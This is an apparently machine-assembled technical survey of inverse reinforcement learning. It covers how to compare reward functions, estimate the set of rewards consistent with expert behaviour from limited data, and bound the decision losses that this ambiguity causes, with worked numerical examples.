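Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They measured how well each distance correlated with regret, this time counting only optimal policies. With Euclidean lengths throughout, the correlation was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Replacing Euclidean lengths with sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. With an unfavourable choice of lengths, the correlation for one variant of EPIC fell to 0.052.

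### Comparing data sources without a distance

Some comparisons between data sources need no distance at all. Skalse and Abate define the ambiguity of a source f as the way it divides all rewards into sets, where two rewards belong to the same set if f produces the same data for both. The source can never separate rewards within a set. A source f is no more ambiguous than a source g if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

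Every set of reward functions that f leaves indistinguishable then fits inside a single such set for g. In mathematical terms, f's partition refines g's. The earlier test for whether an ambiguity is harmless uses the same condition, with the user's purpose in place of the second data source.

For example, a Boltzmann-rational expert takes the best actions most often, so its choice frequencies reveal which actions are optimal. But the optimal actions do not determine the frequencies, since B is the best choice whether the expert picks it 70 or 88 per cent of the time. The noisy expert's behaviour is therefore strictly less ambiguous than the optimal expert's. More generally, anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so if choice frequencies are too ambiguous for some purpose, any summary of them is too.

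Refinement is only a partial order, so it leaves some pairs of sources unranked. Suppose the true weights are (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.1, 0) or (0.1, 1).

| Source | Sets it cannot separate | Euclidean diameter of each set |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the first weight | {(0, 0), (0, 1)} and {(0.1, 0), (0.1, 1)} | 1 |
| Reveals the second weight | {(0, 0), (0.1, 0)} and {(0, 1), (0.1, 1)} | 0.1 |

Only the first source separates (0, 0) from (0.1, 0), and only the second separates (0, 0) from (0, 1), so neither refines the other. An observer with both sources can separate all four rewards.

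Comparing two sources' upper and lower diameters, their worst and best cases, does not settle which source is more informative. In the example, the first source's lower diameter is ten times the second's upper diameter, yet the first source is not less informative in the refinement sense. If f refines g, each of f's sets lies inside one of g's, so neither of f's diameters can exceed the corresponding diameter of g. A source with a larger diameter than another therefore does not refine it, but the other source may not refine the first either.

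Using a STARC distance changes the earlier verdicts on the experts. For a noisy expert with a known temperature, the rewards that fit differ only by shaping and by changes that average out over next states. Skalse and Abate conclude that the upper and lower diameters are both zero, even though the Euclidean diameter is infinite. (This holds only for the environment used in the distance, and a new environment can make the remaining differences matter.)

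For an optimal expert, Skalse and Abate assume that it uses every action that ties for best. They find that the lower diameter is zero but the upper diameter is positive in all but the most trivial environments. In the two-state world, an expert that always chooses B leaves two unknown shortfalls, one for choosing A in each state. If π in the first STARC step also always chooses B, then c is minus the shortfall for each move into A and zero for the other moves. The shortfalls can be any positive numbers, so dividing by the length turns them into a quarter of the unit circle. Its ends are √2 apart, which gives a diameter of 0.71 after halving. (With a random π the diameter is 0.83.)

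Ties make such an expert more informative. If it chooses freely between staying in A and moving to B, but always stays once in B, only one shortfall is positive. Dividing by the length then leaves a single point, so the diameter is zero and the observer knows the ranking of every policy.

### When the environment is too large to list

The STARC theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and computing a STARC distance exactly requires the transition probabilities. EPIC does not need those probabilities, but *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing it exactly requires the reward of every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. In larger ones, researchers estimate both distances from samples.

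To estimate STARC distances, an observer can train a neural network to predict V(s) for a fixed policy and then average over sampled moves. Skalse and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot arm with an 11-dimensional state, using Euclidean distance without halving it, so the maximum was 2. A shaped copy of the true reward scored 0.90, although its real distance is 0. A reward with a second, less important target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negative of the true reward 1.71. The estimates rank the rewards correctly but get the sizes of the distances wrong, probably because the method adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase the total. A feasible set with a true diameter of zero could therefore appear to have a large one.

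A simpler substitute is to sample whole trajectories, compute each one's return under both rewards, and correlate the results. This can fail badly if trajectories begin in different states, because shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from every return that starts in s₀. Suppose we sample two trajectories from each starting state in the two-state world, one that always chooses A and one that always chooses B. Their returns under the true reward and the reversed one have a correlation of −1. Shaping both rewards with Φ(B) = 100 and Φ(A) = 0 changes the correlation to 0.98, although the two rewards still rank the policies in opposite orders. Comparing only trajectories with the same starting state avoids the problem.

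Many researchers compare rewards indirectly, by training a policy on the inferred reward and measuring its performance under the true one. Gleave and colleagues point out that this method cannot distinguish a bad reward from a failure of training. It can also miss errors that do not affect the final policy. If the true reward ranks three states A, B, C and the inferred reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent goes to A either way, and the error affects its choice only when A is unavailable.

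"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" reports that sampled EPIC distances predicted fairly well how policies trained on learned rewards would perform in a simulated maze. With moves sampled from a random policy, the distance from the true reward was 0.07 for a reward learned from preferences and 0.57 for one learned by adversarial IRL. Policies trained on these two rewards earned true returns of −5.6 and −27.3, compared with −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward.

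They also designed a reward to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot and an expert almost never does, so the estimated distance between the two rewards was 0.017 with random moves and 0.00005 with expert moves. A policy trained on the designed reward scored only −30.4. Mixing random and expert moves reached the spot often enough to raise the estimate to 0.40.

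## How accurately can the set of fitting rewards be estimated from limited data?

Observers usually have to estimate the agent's policy and the environment's transition probabilities from samples. The feasible set they compute from these estimates, F̂, therefore differs from the true one, F. The distance between F̂ and F is a separate issue from the size of F.

Suppose the fuel used on each of the dispatcher's routes varies from day to day. With exact averages, a parcel is worth between 0.5 and 3 litres. With averages from a few weeks of records, the observer might calculate a range of 0.6 to 3.3. Each endpoint of this estimate is off by at most 0.3. More records would reduce that error, but the true range would still be 2.5 litres wide. Observing imperfect experts can shrink the true set, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* shows that estimating it then requires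 more samples.

### The Hausdorff distance

The usual measure of this error is the Hausdorff distance. For a distance d between individual rewards,

haus(F, F̂) = max { sup over r in F of inf over r̂ in F̂ of d(r, r̂), sup over r̂ in F̂ of inf over r in F of d(r, r̂) },

where inf, the infimum, is the counterpart of sup for minima. The first term finds the fitting reward that lies farthest from the estimated set, and the second finds the estimated reward that lies farthest from the true set. For the ranges 0.5 to 3 and 0.6 to 3.3, the terms are 0.1 and 0.3, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.3.

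*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) compares two similar requirements to recall and precision. Reporting every possible reward would give perfect recall, and reporting only the zero reward would give perfect precision, because the zero reward always fits. A small Hausdorff distance rules out both strategies. It also means the estimated set is about the right size, since the diameters of the two sets can differ by at most twice that distance.

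Earlier analyses measured the error only for a reference reward in each set. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, takes the worst case over both sets. Its guarantee therefore covers whichever reward the user picks later, which suits an approach designed to postpone that choice.

### How errors in the estimates reach the set

The observer estimates p(s′ | s, a) by the share of times that action a in state s led to s′, and the expert's policy by the actions it took in each state. These estimates then go into the recipe for rewards that make an expert optimal. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the recipe is

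r(s, a) = Ψ(s) − E[Ψ(s′)] − c(s, a),

where all the terms may also depend on the time step, and the shortfall c is zero for the expert's own actions.

To compare the two sets, keep Ψ and c fixed and swap the true transitions and policy for the estimated ones. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and n steps remain, neither Ψ nor c needs to exceed n in size. An error in the transitions therefore changes the reward by at most n times Σ|p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)|. An error about the policy matters only if the observer is wrong about whether the expert ever takes the action, in which case the shortfall wrongly appears or disappears. Let m be 1 for such a mistake and 0 otherwise, and let ρ be the largest value of

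n(m + Σ|p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)|)

over all states, actions and time steps. The swapped reward is then within ρ of the original, but it may stray outside the range from −1 to 1. Dividing it by 1 + ρ brings it back, and it still fits because scaling preserves optimality. An entry r has become (r + x)/(1 + ρ) with |x| ≤ ρ, which differs from r by at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). The same argument works in the other direction, so with d as the largest difference between entries,

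haus(F, F̂) ≤ 2ρ/(1 + ρ).

Suppose an action leads to either of two states with probability 0.5, the observer estimates 0.52 and 0.48, and ten steps remain. Then ρ = 0.4 and the bound is 0.57, which is poor for rewards between −1 and 1. Estimates of 0.501 and 0.499 would lower the bound to 0.04.

An action the expert rarely takes can cause a larger error. If the expert takes an action one time in a thousand, an observer who sees 1,000 choices in that state has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. Under every reward in the true set, that action ties for best, but if the observer misses it, the estimated set also includes rewards that make it arbitrarily bad.

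Restrictions that shrink the feasible set can make this estimate unstable. In a version of a counterexample from *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the expert chooses an action that leads to state X with probability 0.501 and to Y otherwise. The alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. If rewards depend only on the state, the expert must like X at least as much as Y. An observer who estimates 0.499 instead of 0.501 concludes the opposite. The true set contains the reward 1 for X and −1 for Y, but the nearest reward in the estimated set is zero for both, at a distance of 1. If the reward could also depend on the action, adding 0.002 for the expert's action would make that reward fit the estimated probabilities. Requiring the expert's action to beat the alternatives by a margin can also make the estimate unstable. If only the most extreme rewards meet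 the margin under the true transitions, none may meet it under the estimated ones, which would leave the estimated set empty.

### How many samples it takes

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of time steps. The observer wants a Hausdorff distance of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the observer knows the expert's policy and has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state, action and time step. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the number of samples must then grow at least as fast as

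(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S),

and that sampling every combination equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

A rough calculation explains most of the formula. The bound on the Hausdorff distance requires an error of about ε/H in each next-state distribution. With N samples, the total error in a distribution over S states is about √(S/N), so N must be about SH²/ε². Multiplying by the SAH combinations of state, action and time step gives H³S²A/ε². If the transitions do not change over time, the observer can pool samples from all time steps, which removes one factor of H.

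The extra S comes from requiring the guarantee to cover every reward. For a single reward, the observer only needs to estimate the average of one function Ψ over the next states, and the number of samples this takes does not depend on the number of states. A guarantee for the whole set must hold for every Ψ, so the observer has to estimate the whole next-state distribution.

The lower and upper bounds on the number of samples grow at the same rate but differ greatly in size. With 20 states, 4 actions, 20 time steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the explicit lower bound is about 390,000 samples and the explicit upper bound is about 140 billion. Neither is much use for planning an experiment, but both imply that halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples.

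Since the growth rates match, later algorithms for this problem can improve only the constants and logarithmic factors. More recent work has changed the problem. Kim and colleagues, for instance, give conditions under which the second term of the Hausdorff distance goes to zero without an optimal expert, but they do not bound the first term. In their work on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli study the largest loss the set could cause in a given use, rather than the set itself.

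### Exploring without a simulator

Outside a simulator, an observer has to travel to a state to learn about it. Lindner and colleagues designed the AceIRL algorithm for this case. In each round, it calculates how uncertain the reward still is for every state and action, identifies the policies that could still be optimal, and explores in the way that should most reduce the uncertainty about those policies. For rewards of a fixed maximum size, the number of samples it needs grows at worst as H⁵SA/ε², the same as their bound for uniform sampling with a simulator. A second bound can be lower when the best actions are clearly better than the rest.

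One of the environments used to test AceIRL has four paths with unknown transition probabilities, and one path contains a goal. Averaged over 50 runs, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to bring the regret below 40 per cent of its maximum. Random exploration needed 17,800, and uniform sampling with a simulator needed 1,900. In a small grid world, AceIRL did no better than random exploration. These tests measure the policy obtained from one recovered reward, so they are only indirect evidence of how accurately the set of fitting rewards was estimated.

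Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that the error measure behind AceIRL is too weak. They construct pairs of problems whose distance is 0 under that measure but 1 under their own, which compares rewards built from the same Ψ and c. They calculate that AceIRL's rate becomes H⁴S²A/ε² when it has to cover all rewards at once. Their own algorithm achieves this rate under the stricter measure, but they prove this only for extremely small errors, with ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. That threshold is about 10⁻¹⁷ for 10 time steps, 10 states and 2 actions. Their lower bound is H³SA·min(S, A)/ε².

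### When the data are fixed

Often the observer has only a fixed set of recordings and cannot explore. Zhao and colleagues gave the first guarantee for this offline setting. Their algorithm lowers its reward estimate where data are scarce, which makes overestimates unlikely. The guarantee is weaker for policies that often take actions rarely seen in the recordings.

*Offline Inverse RL* takes a different approach. It first relaxes the feasible set so that the expert has to be optimal only from the starting states, and its behaviour in states it never reaches no longer matters. Even so, the observer can't learn this set if some actions never appear in the data, because nobody knows where they lead. The paper therefore replaces it with two sets that the observer can learn:

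- The inner set contains the rewards that fit under every transition model consistent with the recordings.
- The outer set contains the rewards that fit under at least one such model.

The true set always lies between the inner and outer sets. Suppose an expert takes a bridge to B, and no recording shows anyone taking the tunnel, which might lead to B or C. Consider rewards that give 0 for taking the bridge, t for taking the tunnel, 1 for reaching B and 3 for reaching C. If the tunnel always leads to C, the expert is optimal only when 1 ≥ t + 3, so the inner set requires t ≤ −2. If it always leads to B, the condition is 1 ≥ t + 1, so the outer set allows any t ≤ 0. If the tunnel actually leads to each place half the time, the correct limit is −1, but no one can learn that from more recordings of the bridge.

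The paper's simpler algorithm, IRLO, estimates the transition probabilities of recorded moves, treats those estimates as exact, and allows any probabilities for unrecorded moves. If the recordings included ten trips through the tunnel, five of them to C, IRLO would set the limit at −1 for both sets. With so few trips, the limit could easily be wrong.

The second algorithm, PIRLO, also allows for sampling error. If the share of trips to C could plausibly be anything from 20 to 80 per cent, the tunnel's destination is worth between 1.4 and 2.6 on average. PIRLO would then put the limit at −1.6 for the inner set and −0.4 for the outer set. However few the samples, with probability at least 1 − δ the inner set contains only rewards that fit and the outer set contains all of them. This lets the observer classify any candidate reward as fitting, not fitting or undecided. An empty inner set and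 an outer set of all rewards would also meet this guarantee, so the paper separately proves that PIRLO's sets converge to the right ones.

This protection requires more data. The number of recorded trajectories IRLO needs grows as H³Z/ε², apart from terms in δ and the number of states, where Z is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that the recorded behaviour can reach. PIRLO needs additional trajectories, whose number grows as H⁶/(qε²), where q is the smallest probability with which that behaviour makes any of the expert's moves. The number of expert demonstrations needed does not depend on ε, because the paper assumes a deterministic expert, so seeing each state once is enough. If the rarest state appears in 1 per cent of demonstrations, about 300 demonstrations give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

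Recordings of the expert alone have a more serious limitation. *Offline Inverse RL* proves that, with only this data, every reward function in the inner set must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. This is because the data can't rule out that another action leads to exactly the same future. Suppose a student studies instead of going out. The obvious explanation may be that going out is more fun in the moment but studying is better in the long run, yet no reward function that fits this explanation can be in the inner set. Recordings of what happens after a night out would solve the problem.

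*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) estimates only an average member of the feasible set. For an optimal expert, the observer can calculate this average from the states the expert visits and the actions it takes there, which makes it much easier to estimate than the whole set. However, the average does not show how far the other fitting rewards lie from it.

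### Large state spaces and the compatibility score

Sampling every state is impossible when there are millions of them. Reinforcement learning researchers often address this by assuming a linear MDP, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in a few known features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that even under this assumption, the number of expert samples needed to estimate the feasible set still grows in proportion to the number of states if the expert's policy is unknown.

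A one-step example in *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) shows why limited data may not be enough to estimate the set accurately. Each of a million states offers the same two actions, and the reward is θ for the first and 0 for the second, with θ between −1 and 1. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, every θ from 0 to 1 fits. If it takes the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 fits. An observer who has not checked every state cannot tell these cases apart, and the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of fitting θ is 1.

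The feasible set is so sensitive because a reward either fits or does not. Lazzati and colleagues propose a score for how badly a reward r fits:

C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r),

where J*(r) is the best achievable return under r and J_E(r) is the expert's return. The feasible set contains the rewards with a score of 0. In the example, if all states are equally likely, a single exception raises the score of θ = 1 from 0 to only 0.000001.

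Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the score with an expert who chooses a muffin over cake and soup.

| Reward for muffin | Reward for cake | Reward for soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

None of the three rewards is in the feasible set, but the first two are close to it. Those two differ completely on cake and soup, so the score does not resolve the ambiguity.

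Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment until it can estimate the best return for any reward, and estimates the expert's return by averaging over demonstrations. It accepts a reward if the best return exceeds the expert's by less than a threshold. In a linear MDP with d features, Lazzati and colleagues prove that it needs on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration and H³d·log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. Neither number depends on the number of states. There is less to gain in small environments, where scoring all rewards accurately takes on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better.

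If every estimated score is within ε of the true one, accepting rewards with estimated scores of at most ε includes the whole feasible set and excludes every reward with a true score above 2ε. But some rewards may pass just because they are small. Multiplying a reward by 0.001 also multiplies its score by 0.001, so even a reward that reverses the expert's preferences passes if it is scaled close enough to zero. The threshold is therefore informative only for rewards on a comparable scale.

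## What does the ambiguity cost when the reward is used?

A large feasible set is harmless if all its members lead to the same decision. Skalse and Abate work out when this happens for a reward used in the same environment where the expert was observed. Their results assume unlimited data and a correct behavioural model.

| How the expert behaves | Do all fitting rewards have the true optimal policies? | Do they rank all policies correctly? |
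|---|---|---|
| Noisily, under either softmax model | Yes | Yes |
| Optimally, using every action that ties for best | Yes | Not in general |
| Optimally, breaking ties in some other way | Not in general | Not in general |

With a noisy expert, the user can therefore optimise any reward that fits, and even a poor optimiser compares policies correctly. The last row differs from the one above it because the zero reward may still fit.

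### A different environment

These guarantees no longer hold when the transition probabilities change. Under all three behavioural models, the observer cannot distinguish rewards that have the same average over next states. Skalse and Abate prove that if the new probabilities differ for even one action in one state, the feasible set contains two rewards whose STARC distance in the new environment is 1, the maximum, whichever policy the observer saw.

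Suppose a commuter chooses between a bus, worth 4, and a ferry that is equally likely to land at the north or south pier. Landing at the north pier is worth 5 + k, and landing at the south pier is worth 5 − k. The ferry is worth 5 on average for every k, so the commuter's choices give no information about k. Now suppose the ferry company changes how often the boat lands at the north pier.

| k | Ferry's value, 50% north | Ferry's value, 90% north | Ferry's value, 51% north |
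|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 5.1 |
| −5 | 5 | 1 | 4.9 |
| −100 | 5 | −75 | 3 |

At 90 per cent, the reward with k = 5 favours the ferry and the one with k = −5 favours the bus. At 51 per cent, both favour the ferry, but the one with k = −100 still favours the bus. Because k has no limit, even a tiny change in the probabilities can reverse the decision.

If rewards may depend only on the state and action, k disappears, but shaping can cause the same problem. With γ = 0.9, suppose we change the original reward by adding 45 for boarding the ferry and subtracting 100 for leaving the north pier at the next step. If half the boats land at the north pier, the expected discounted loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45, so the two changes cancel. If 90 per cent land there, the expected loss is 81, and the ferry becomes much less attractive than under the original reward.

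Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 immediately, or take a detour that gives 0 now and 2 one step later. With γ = 0.9 the detour is worth 1.8, and it would also be worth 1.8 if it gave −9 now and 12 one step later. With γ = 0.8 the two versions are worth 1.6 and 0.6, so the detour is still better than the immediate reward only in the first version. Skalse and Abate prove that any change of discount factor again produces the maximum STARC distance whenever the agent's actions can affect where it goes.

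These theorems concern the two most different rewards in the set, and an algorithm may well return a reward that transfers better than in this worst case. Skalse and Abate note that transfer is more likely to work if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm is biased towards simple rewards. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) state in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward learnt from a noisy expert transfers only if the demonstrations identify enough of what matters in the new environment. They therefore choose further environments in which to observe the expert.

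A user with only one environment can select a single reward by convention. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) does this by fixing the average immediate reward in every state under a chosen anchor policy. Errors in the estimated reward then affect the policy for the new environment. Solving the equations for both environments together removes the first-order effect of one such error, the amount by which the estimated values in the old environment fail to satisfy their equation, but sampling errors remain. The paper's regret bounds apply to the anchored reward, so they do not cover errors from a wrong anchor.

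### Measuring the loss for each use

Lazzati and Metelli measure how large the loss from a wrong decision could be, rather than whether two rewards lead to the same decision. They describe each use of a reward by the options open to the user and a loss L(r, x), the loss from choosing option x if r is the true reward.

| Use | The user's choice x | Loss if r is the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in a new environment | A policy | Best possible return minus the return of x |
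| Imitating an expert | A policy | Difference between the expert's return and that of x |
| Comparing two policies | A number | Distance from x to the true difference in their returns |
| Reporting the reward | A reward | Distance between x and r |

Many IRL methods pick some reward from the feasible set F and make the best choice for it. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the x whose largest loss over F is smallest. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for this use:

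U = min over x of max over r in F of L(r, x).

If the true reward is in the feasible set F, the user loses at most U, the uninformativeness of the demonstrations. For the same demonstrations, U can be low when the reward is used for imitation and high when it is used for planning in a different environment.

Suppose three actions pay 1, 0 and 0 under one fitting reward and 0.9, 1 and 0 under another. The rewards disagree about the best action, so they fail the earlier test for harmless ambiguity. But always taking the first action costs at most 0.1. Taking it with probability 10/11 and the second action otherwise costs 0.091 under either reward, and this is the uninformativeness. (Lazzati and Metelli suggest mixing the two actions equally for an example of this form, but here that would cost 0.5 under the first reward.)

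If U is too high, the user can collect more feedback or make stronger assumptions. Assuming the expert is exactly optimal, rather than nearly optimal, shrinks the feasible set and usually lowers U. But if the expert is not exactly optimal, the true reward may lie outside the set, and the calculated U no longer bounds the loss.

Some imitation algorithms, including Abbeel and Ng's, already make this kind of worst-case choice.

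### When the best reward does not fit the data

Sometimes the user has to report a reward before knowing how it will be used. If the loss is a distance, the best report is the centre of the smallest ball containing F (the Chebyshev centre), and the uninformativeness is the ball's radius. With Euclidean distance, this radius is always between 50 and 71 per cent of the diameter of F.

The lower limit holds for any distance. Let r₁ and r₂ be the members of F that are farthest apart and c the centre. By the triangle inequality,

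diameter = d(r₁, r₂) ≤ d(r₁, c) + d(c, r₂) ≤ 2 × radius.

The upper limit comes from Jung's theorem for Euclidean distance in n dimensions:

radius ≤ √(n/(2(n + 1))) × diameter.

An equilateral triangle reaches this limit, with a radius of 58 per cent of its diameter. As n grows, the limit approaches 71 per cent.

The centre need not belong to F. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which rewards have three entries, distance is the largest difference between corresponding entries, and F is the solid with corners (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). The centre is (0, 0, 0), which is at distance 1 from every corner. It does not fit the data, because the entries of every reward in F sum to at least 1. Any reward that does fit has an entry of at least 1/3, so its worst error is at least 4/3. With Euclidean distance, the centre of a closed, bounded convex set always belongs to the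 set.

A planning example shows why someone might deliberately use a reward that does not fit. Suppose a guest values a vegetarian dish at 0.5, and either fish at 1 and meat at 0, or meat at 1 and fish at 0. A host who serves fish or meat could lose 1, while one who serves the vegetarian dish loses 0.5 either way. To make an optimiser choose the vegetarian dish, the host has to give it the highest reward. Neither fitting reward does this, nor does any weighted average of the two.

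When the loss comes from planning, it can violate the triangle inequality, and the diameter can then be much larger than the unavoidable loss. Suppose an optimal expert always goes to B and receives a reward of at most 1 per step for ten steps. If the user stays in the same environment and reports r_B = 1 and r_A = 0, the optimiser goes to B and loses nothing under any reward that fits the data. The radius is therefore 0, and the data are sufficient for the task. But a user who chooses arbitrarily from the feasible set could report the zero reward, and the optimiser may then go to A and lose all 10, so the diameter is 10.

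### Comparing two policies

The calculation is especially simple for the difference in return between two policies. This difference is (d₁ − d₂)·r, where d₁ and d₂ are the policies' occupancy measures, which list how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state. As r ranges over a closed, bounded, convex feasible set, the difference takes every value in an interval [m, M].

If the user guesses x, the worst error is the distance to the farther end of the interval, so the best guess and its worst error are

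x = (m + M)/2 and U = (M − m)/2.

M − m equals the directional width of F along d₁ − d₂ times the length of d₁ − d₂. Ambiguity in other directions does not affect this comparison.

For the dispatcher, a parcel was worth between 0.5 and 3 litres of fuel. If one plan delivers two more parcels than another but uses four more litres, its advantage is 2v − 4 litres, where v is the value of a parcel. This advantage is between −3 and 2, so the dispatcher's answers do not settle which plan is better. The best guess is −0.5, which could be wrong by up to 2.5. If a plan instead delivers four more parcels but uses one more litre, its advantage is between 1 and 11. The best guess could then be wrong by up to 5, but the plan is certainly better because every value in that range is positive.

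### Rob-ReL

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm Rob-ReL (Robustness for Reward Learning) estimates this interval from data. It accepts demonstrations from experts whose suboptimality has a stated limit, as well as comparisons between trajectories and between policies. It first estimates the occupancy measures from recordings and explores the environments where the demonstrations took place to learn their transition probabilities. It then searches the rewards that fit the data for those with the smallest and largest difference in return.

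Both searches are convex optimisation problems. Rob-ReL starts from the zero reward and alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the reward to improve the objective and reduce the penalties for violating constraints, and the second raises the penalty for each constraint the current reward violates. The algorithm averages the rewards it visits to calculate each end of the interval, then returns the interval's midpoint and half its width.

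Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is at most U + ε and the estimate of U is within ε of the correct value. The number of recordings this requires of each policy grows at most as

(SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²))·log(1/δ),

up to logarithmic factors, with S, A and H the numbers of states, actions and time steps as before. Exploring each demonstration environment can require up to about S times as many trajectories. The slack ξ is the amount by which at least one reward satisfies every constraint. An exactly optimal expert leaves no slack, because its return can't exceed the best possible return, so the theorem requires each expert's declared limit to be above zero. A limit close to zero makes ξ small and the required number of recordings large.

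In an experiment with Rob-ReL, a simulated person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The items lie on a three-lane road, and the task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left over five steps. The true difference is 0.39. From six pieces of feedback (demonstrations and comparisons), Rob-ReL placed the difference between −0.62 and 1.02. Its estimate was 0.2, which could be off by at most 0.82.

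The actual error was 0.19, but the interval contains zero, so the feedback did not establish which policy Alice prefers. An arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have produced an error of up to 1.64. The test used the exact policies and transition probabilities, so all of this uncertainty comes from partial identifiability. The test does not show how Rob-ReL performs with limited data.

### Planning with the average reward

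A user can also minimise the average loss over the feasible set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, which appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2026, develops this approach for planning in new environments and under new constraints. If w(r) is the weight on reward r, the total weighted loss of a policy π is

∫ w(r)[J*(r) − J(π; r)] dr,

where J*(r) is the best achievable return and J(π; r) is the return of π. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is linear in r. Minimising the average loss is therefore the same as maximising the return under the average reward, or reward centroid. The user has to solve only one ordinary planning problem.

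The worst-case and average criteria both need a bounded set of rewards. If a policy loses 1 under a reward r that fits an optimal expert, it loses 1,000 under 1,000r, which also fits. Without a bound, the worst-case loss is therefore infinite for any policy that is not optimal under every fitting reward. An equally weighted average is undefined because equal weights over an unbounded set add up to infinity.

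Limiting every entry of the reward to between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. For example, an agent in A might be able to stay or move to B, where it must remain but can choose between two actions. If all four rewards are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the better action in B has an average reward of 1/3, while staying in A has an average reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, leaving A is optimal for 65 per cent of rewards. Each of the two policies that leave A is therefore optimal for 32.5 per cent of rewards, compared with 17.5 per cent for each of the two that stay.

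*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* treats this as a bias. It limits the best returns and the shortfalls instead of the individual rewards, so that each deterministic policy is optimal for an equal volume of rewards. Whether this is more neutral is debatable, since an agent with random tastes would leave A more often. The paper also acknowledges that the volumes may no longer be equal in the new environment.

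The benefit is a simple formula for the average. In the recipe for fitting rewards, the values Ψ are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero and only the shortfalls remain. After removing scale and shift, the centroids are:

- **Optimal expert:** 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other action in a state the expert visits, and 1/A for every action in other states.
- **Maximum-causal-entropy expert:** log π(a | s).
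- **Boltzmann-rational expert:** log(π(a | s)/max_b π(b | s)).

The centroids for the two noisy experts, like the one for the optimal expert, can be estimated from demonstrations alone. If a deterministic optimal expert visits 20 states, and each appears in at least 10 per cent of demonstrations, then 60 demonstrations are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95 per cent probability. Planning with the centroid in the original environment also gives an optimal policy for the true reward.

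In a new environment, the centroid encourages the agent to repeat the expert's actions, even if those actions now have different effects. The paper's simulations use a 10 by 10 grid and reverse the directional controls, so that "left" moves the agent right. One expert had moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The centroid policy resembled a policy designed to match the expert's state and action frequencies as closely as possible, except that the centroid policy gave every visited state equal importance. The simulations do not measure how much true reward either policy earned.

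Suppose such an expert moves right three times and then stays put, and the new agent starts in the same cell with the controls reversed. With γ = 0.95, planning with the centroid takes the agent to the expert's final cell, where it stays. With γ = 0.7, the agent presses "right" in the starting cell, which moves it left, then returns and repeats this forever. If the expert wanted to reach the final cell, the second agent never achieves that goal.

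### Worst case or average?

The two criteria can disagree even when the set is small. Suppose a new policy earns x and the old one earns 0.4, and the data establish only that x and another weight y are non-negative and sum to at most 1. If the new policy is a mistake it costs at most 0.4, while keeping the old one could cost 0.6, so the worst-case criterion favours the new policy. But the average of x over this triangle is 1/3, so the average criterion favours the old one. (A user who can randomise reduces the worst expected loss to 0.24 by choosing the new policy 60 per cent of the time.)

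The best argument for the worst-case criterion is that its guarantee holds without deciding how much each possible reward should count. If the reward has nine non-negative weights that sum to at most 1, the average of x falls to 0.1, although the data still allow any value from 0 to 1. The extra weights change the average even though they are irrelevant to the choice, while the worst-case losses stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

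The same example shows why someone might prefer the average. Only 0.2 per cent of the nine-dimensional set has x above 0.5, so the worst-case criterion gives great influence to a tiny part of the set. If the uniform weights reasonably describe the user's beliefs, keeping the old policy is the better choice. Averaging is also easier to compute, because the worst-case choice for planning is generally hard to find, for the same reason that the diameter is.

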